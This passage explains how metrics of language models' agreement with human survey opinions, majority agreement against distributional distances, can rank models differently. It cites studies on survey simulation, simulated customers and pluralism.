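To see how often this happens, the Amazon team used the original code to retrain one of the seven models, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, and tested it on 7,329 combinations of country and question. On average, training improved both kinds of score, lowering total variation distance from 0.50 to 0.26 and raising top-rank match from 0.37 to 0.54.

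Training reduced the distance on 82.5% of questions, but the model's top answer was still wrong on 45.9% of those. A researcher who looked only at the distance would count these as successes. On 21.4% of all questions, the trained model had a distance below 0.3 but the wrong top answer.

Training caused few of the errors counted in the 45.9%. Among the questions where the distance fell, the top answer went from right to wrong on 4.9% and was wrong both before and after on another 41%. Training corrected far more top answers than it made wrong.

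The 45.9% is also almost the same as the 46.0% error rate over all test questions after training. So knowing that the distance had fallen on a question gave practically no information about whether the model now had the right top answer.

One score in the original study can't detect a wrong top answer. The paper calls it "earth mover distance", another name for the Wasserstein distance. But the Amazon team found that the code treats the two lists of shares as samples of numbers, not as weights on the answer options, so it ignores which option each share belongs to. If people split 70/30 and a model answers 30/70, the distance is 0, a perfect score. The paper's large improvements on this measure therefore show only that the trained models had learned how uneven people's answers usually are.

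### A documented reversal between two chatbots

The same study found a ranking reversal between two language models on questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys that were not used in training. The researchers computed the Jensen–Shannon similarity between the model's answers and each country's, and the share of questions on which the model's top answer matched the country's most common one. Both scores used the same questions, human answers and token probabilities. The table gives averages for ten countries before and after the survey training.

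| Model | Similarity, before | Majority agreement, before | Similarity, after | Majority agreement, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.690 | 36.0% | 0.725 | 44.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.617 | 47.2% | 0.767 | 56.2% |

Before the survey training, Vicuna matches the spread of people's answers more closely, but Llama 3 picks the most common answer much more often. The same reversal appears in a second group of 11 countries, where Vicuna has a similarity of 0.668 and majority agreement of 34.6%, compared with 0.613 and 44.6% for Llama 3. Both models are tuned, and Vicuna is a version of Llama 2 trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT.

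After the survey training, Llama 3 leads on both scores, so the reversal disappears. This suggests that Llama 3 had scored lower on similarity because its probabilities were too concentrated, and that training on real distributions corrected this while preserving its lead on top answers.

The study also tested the base version of Llama 3 8B. Before any survey training, its average similarity on the World Values Survey was 0.765, compared with 0.613 for the tuned version. The researchers write that the tuned version chose the majority answer more often in most countries, so the ranking probably reversed. However, they show majority agreement by country only in charts, and their description doesn't separate the results before survey training from those after it. After survey training, the tuned version was slightly ahead on similarity too, at 0.823 against 0.812.

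Ziaei found a weaker contrast of this kind. The study's most accurate model, a version of Tulu 3 further trained on World Values Survey answers, correctly predicted 57.9% of individual respondents' answers, compared with 50.3% for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. The base model had the smaller Wasserstein distance, 0.52 against 0.55, but the intervals overlap almost completely. Always giving the most common answer for each country and question would have scored 63.2%, higher than either model.

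### Simulated customers

Companies want to use simulated people for market research, where both kinds of score matter. A business choosing between two packages needs to know which one most customers prefer, while one setting a production budget needs to know what share of customers prefers each.

*Posterior Twins* comes from Twinning Labs, which sells simulations of customers. The reversal between the company's Alpha system and the general-purpose models also appears among its four systems.

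| System | Modal accuracy | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| TL-Twin Alpha | 0.705 | 1.16 |
| TL-Twin Beta | 0.728 | 2.20 |
| TL-Twin Gamma | 0.749 | 2.28 |
| TL-Twin Delta | 0.750 | 2.36 |

The order by modal accuracy is the exact reverse of the order by distance, although Gamma and Delta are practically tied on accuracy.

"Modal accuracy" here doesn't count how often a system finds the most common answer. If $\hat{s}$ is the system's most common answer and $s^*$ is people's, on a scale from $s_{\min}$ to $s_{\max}$, the score is

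$$1-\frac{|\hat{s}-s^*|}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}} .$$

On a seven-point scale, a system scores 0.83 when its most common answer is 5 and people's is 6. A score of 0.750 therefore doesn't mean that a system was right on three questions out of four, and the gaps between systems' scores can't be converted into numbers of questions.

Modal accuracy also divides by the length of the scale, but the vendor's Wasserstein distance doesn't. A few questions with long scales could therefore dominate the distance without having extra influence on the accuracy, which could explain part of the reversal. Twinning Labs publishes no confidence intervals and keeps the design of its systems private, so the results are hard to check.

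Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, used survey data that the models are unlikely to have seen, because the researchers never published it. In the 2010 survey, 52 South Koreans in their twenties said which of three brands of instant noodles they would buy, and how many packs, under 12 promotions such as coupons and free gifts. The researchers had ten models answer as these respondents, and compared the models with simple programs built from the human answers.

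One of these programs always names the brand that most people chose under each promotion, so it has perfect majority agreement. Another always gives the shares of human answers pooled over all 12 promotions. The first program's Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.216, worse than the 0.074 for the pooled shares and the 0.109 for an even split, which ignores both the brands and the promotions.

A good enough model can avoid the trade-off. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a divergence of 0.014 on brand choice and the smallest average error in brand share.

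Two models swapped order on the number of packs bought, depending on whether they were scored on the average or the full distribution, though this comparison doesn't involve top answers. Qwen3-VL-8B came closest to people's average purchase, with a mean error of 0.73 packs against 1.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini had the smaller Wasserstein distance, 1.47 against 1.81. The pooled human answers scored 0.64, better than all ten models.

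Some of the lower rankings are unreliable. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions can never be smaller than the difference between their averages, yet it is in the published figures for Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each of these models, the published distance and difference in averages can't both come from the same set of answers.

In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models increasingly detailed profiles of real respondents. The models got better at guessing each person's answer, with diminishing returns, but their pooled answers sometimes moved further from the real distribution. A best guess for each person tends to leave out minority answers.

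### When two distances disagree

Distributional scores can also disagree with each other, as they did for the two tuned models that answered gender-related OpinionQA questions. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, had six models reproduce a survey of 20 practitioners in security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's computers for attacks. The models looked close to the practitioners by Jensen–Shannon divergence. The ranking changed markedly, and most models looked poor, by chi-square divergence:

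$$\chi^2(M\,\|\,H)=\sum_i\frac{(M(i)-H(i))^2}{H(i)} .$$

Chi-square divergence divides by the human share, which greatly magnifies errors on rare answers, and the models gave rare answers too much weight. If people split 60/38/2, a model that answers 50/40/10 has a smaller Jensen–Shannon divergence than one that answers 80/18/2 (0.024 against 0.037), but its chi-square divergence is twice as large (0.34 against 0.17). Almost all of the 0.34 comes from the 8 extra points on the rarest answer.

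The same thing happens, less dramatically, with total variation and Wasserstein distance. On the General Social Survey, the Amazon personas from survey answers did worse than the bell curve on total variation but tied with it on Wasserstein distance, at 0.38. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, found that on one set of questions, shopping-history personas had the lowest total variation distance of all the methods they tried, at 0.309, though the prompt without a persona was almost level at 0.311. The prompt without a persona had the lowest Wasserstein distance, at 0.474, against 0.532 for the shopping-history personas.

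## When is one model "more aligned" with people than another?

Whether one model is "more aligned" than another depends on what the model is for. Majority agreement suits a model that must give one answer for someone to act on, and a distributional score suits a model that is meant to represent a population's opinions. Neither score measures whether the popular answers are good, or whether a single reply presents several views, which may be the best way to answer a contested question.

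### Majority agreement suits single answers

Suppose a chatbot has to take a side on a yes/no question to which 70% of people would say yes. If it always says yes, it agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. If it matches the human distribution exactly, saying yes 70% of the time, it agrees with that person only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). In general,

$$P(\text{agreement})=\sum_i M_q(i)\,H_q(i) .$$

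The chance that a model's answer matches a randomly chosen person's is the average share of people who chose each answer, weighted by the model's probabilities. It is highest when the model puts all its probability on the most common answer, a concentration that distributional scores penalize.

Johnson, Reddick and Smith (2025), in *Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inference Quality Benchmark*, plan to use a score of this kind to test how well models reflect the values of Black Americans. Each answer a model gives would score the share of respondents who chose it. They prefer this to a majority label, which discards the other answers, but a model would still score highest by always giving the most common answer. On KorNAT, the Korean benchmark they are adapting, the highest possible score was 0.450, so even a perfect model would agree with fewer than half of the respondents on average.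 Merging the five answer options into disagree, neutral and agree raised the maximum to 0.626.

Many decisions also depend only on which option is most popular, so *RADIUS* scores the top option separately. Consistency matters too, since two customers with the same complaint should get the same answer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) accept in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that randomness is undesirable when a model's behavior needs tight control.

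A model can agree with the majority on every question and still resemble almost nobody. If people split 60/40 on each of ten unrelated questions, only 0.6% of them hold the majority view on all ten. Real opinions are related, so the true share would be higher, but it could still be small.

### Distributional scores suit simulated populations

A model that simulates a population has to reproduce minority opinions, or its results will be wrong. If a chatbot that advises millions of people always sides with the majority, none of them hears the minority view from it. Sorensen and colleagues argue that AI systems should reflect human diversity, partly because exposure to different ideas improves deliberation.

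A model can get a good distributional score and still leave out minority answers. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70/20/10 across three answers and a model that splits 70/30/0. The total variation distance is only 0.1 and the model's top answer matches the group's, yet the model never gives an answer that one person in ten chose. They recommend checking separately for answers that a model leaves out.

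Matching the split of opinion doesn't help individual users much either, because each still gets one answer and doesn't learn that other people disagree. Sorensen and colleagues add that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious target population, and that for many open-ended questions there are no data on how often people give each answer.

### Popular answers can be bad ones

Santurkar and colleagues warned against optimizing their score partly because a model that copies public opinion also copies its prejudices. Majority agreement and distributional scores reward this differently. If 30% of people hold a prejudiced view, a model that matches the distribution expresses it 30% of the time, while a model that always sides with the majority never does. But the model that sides with the majority would express the view every time if 60% of people held it.

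*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), which tested models on moral dilemmas in different languages, concludes that developers must decide which human preferences are too harmful or parochial to reproduce. Wu and Bodhwani similarly separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it. For example, a tool for public debate might deliberately emphasize neglected arguments, which would lower its distributional score even though it was doing its job. But somebody then has to choose where to depart from public opinion, and neither score provides a basis for that choice.

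### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can reflect a range of views:

- Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism means faithfully taking on a particular perspective, such as a philosophy or the values of a group, when asked.
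- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a named population does.

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change. An Overton-pluralistic reply describes all three positions. If a steerable model is told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, it reasons consistently from that priority. A distributionally pluralistic model gives one position per reply, choosing the three positions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

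Distributional scores measure only distributional pluralism, and majority agreement measures none of the three kinds of pluralism. The three kinds can also conflict. A model that describes all three positions in every reply never answers as a single resident would, so it can't match the residents' distribution of answers. A reply that also stated how many people hold each position would convey both range and proportions, but it would be a description of opinion, like the percentages in readout tests.

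A model steered toward a broadly defined group may stereotype it, and a model that presents every view may make a fringe position seem as well supported as a mainstream one. To avoid this false balance, Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the model state how much support each answer has. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant share of people agree with it. A common prejudice could therefore qualify, so they let developers impose further limits, such as safety rules.

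### Tuned models may put the variety inside one reply

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested whether tuned models lose variety or just present it differently. They drew five replies per question from the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 and from its tuned version, Llama 2 Chat. They also gave the base model a prompt with three sample questions and good answers, which makes it behave more like a chatbot without further training. The 434 questions, from the ConflictingQA dataset, were yes-or-no questions on controversial topics. In the table, overlap is the number of distinct words that two replies to a question share, divided by the number that appear in either.

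| Model | Average length (words) | Overlap between replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 37 | 0.17 |
| Llama 2, base with sample answers | 203 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 412 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98 | 0.45 |

The tuned model's replies were more alike, as earlier studies would predict. But when GPT-4 sorted the replies into "yes", "no", "both" and "other", most of the base model's took one side. The tuned model gave "both" much more often and was more consistent from one reply to the next.

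The tuned model's replies therefore vary less from one to the next, but each reply covers a wider range of views. A multiple-choice survey can't detect that range because the model has to pick one option, and "both" usually isn't on the list. A model that would have explained the disagreement if allowed to answer freely could therefore score worse on both majority agreement and distributional measures.

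Lake and colleagues also looked for useful content that tuning had removed. On 50 open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history is, they compared each tuned reply with five base replies. When a base reply contained something the tuned reply lacked, GPT-4 usually rated that base reply unhelpful. They conclude that most of what tuning removes is low quality.

The study didn't compare the replies with people's opinions, so it shows that the tuned model presented more sides, but not whether they were the ones people hold. Part of the shift may also come from length, since a 37-word reply has little room for two sides. Presenting both sides is also sometimes a poor answer. On the study's question of whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, for example, giving each side equal weight would be false balance.

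More recently, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared models' replies with the views people hold. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, they surveyed 1,208 people, chosen to represent the US population, about eight models' replies to 60 questions. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 means covering every viewpoint. So even if tuning increases the range of views in a reply, most of the possible range is still missing.

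Balance also differs from coverage. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), models that covered more viewpoints tended to be rated less politically neutral, so a cautious, centrist reply may leave out many views. Another benchmark, *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, found that models cover fewer views once users reveal what they believe. Developers can train for coverage directly. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to present several views did so in shorter replies than larger models that were only prompted to.

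### How to read a claim about alignment

A reader needs to know five things to interpret a claim that a model matches people:

- the reference population, since a model can match a national average and misrepresent the groups within it. Johnson and colleagues reject a national target for this reason, arguing that it would erase Black Americans' perspectives.
- the questions, since a different mix of consensus and split questions can change which model wins
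- the readout method, since token probabilities and stated percentages can rank models in opposite orders
- the score, including which distance, since even two distributional scores can disagree
- the baseline, since a score means little without knowing what an even split or some other simple program would get.

Wu and Bodhwani propose a similar reporting standard. It doesn't include a baseline, but researchers would report group sizes and uncertainty whenever they draw conclusions about subgroups.

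The table applies the list to three well-known claims. Santurkar and colleagues claim that human feedback makes models less representative. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) claims that language models match human moral judgment. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* claims that training on survey data improves a simulator.

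| | Feedback makes models less representative | Models match moral judgment | The simulator has improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | US public | Participants in five earlier studies | People in each of 65 countries |
| Questions | 1,498 Pew questions | 464 short moral scenarios | World Values Survey questions |
| Readout | Token probabilities | Ratings, after 16 sample scenarios | Token probabilities |
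| Score | Wasserstein similarity | Correlation between average ratings | Jensen–Shannon similarity, "earth mover distance" |
| Comparison | Base models, demographic groups | Delphi, an older moral judgment model | Same model before training |

The claim about human feedback holds for OpenAI's tuned models of the time, when researchers compare their token probabilities with American survey answers. It is weaker as a general claim, because AI21's tuned model scored almost the same as the base models and the comparison did not include an even split across answers as a baseline.

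The claim about moral judgment rests on a correlation of 0.95 between the ratings of GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and people's average ratings. Santurkar and colleagues found the same model's answers very unlike the spread of American opinion. The two results are compatible because a correlation between averages ignores how much people disagree. Dillion and colleagues point this out, writing that a language model "can act as only a single participant", and call their result an anecdote.

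Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, repeated the test on 30 of the scenarios with four models and found correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. High correlations were easy to get because people rated all 30 acts as clearly good or clearly bad, with every average at least 1.96 points from neutral on a scale from −4 to 4. A program that gave every good act one rating and every bad act another would have a correlation of 0.99 with the published averages. The full set of 464 scenarios may have more intermediate cases, so this doesn't explain away the original result.

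The team then changed a few words in each scenario. For example, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". People's average rating of this scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. Across the 30 new versions, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. Some of that drop is expected, because people's average ratings of the new versions were closer together, and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation. The models are also old, and newer models' ratings may reflect the changes better. Even so, the original claim covers only average ratings on familiar kinds of scenario.

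How much survey training improves a simulator depends on the test questions. For Vicuna 7B, similarity to people's answers rose by about 0.11 on questions the model had trained on for other countries, but only by 0.02 to 0.03 on new questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct gained about 0.2 on new questions, but it started much lower, and the two models finished within about 0.02 of each other.

Before training, replacing the country in the prompt with a random one lowered Vicuna's average similarity only from 0.749 to 0.748, so the model was hardly using the country. The trained models' predictions still varied less between countries than people's answers do. The researchers advise against using any language model, specialized or not, to simulate survey results for now.
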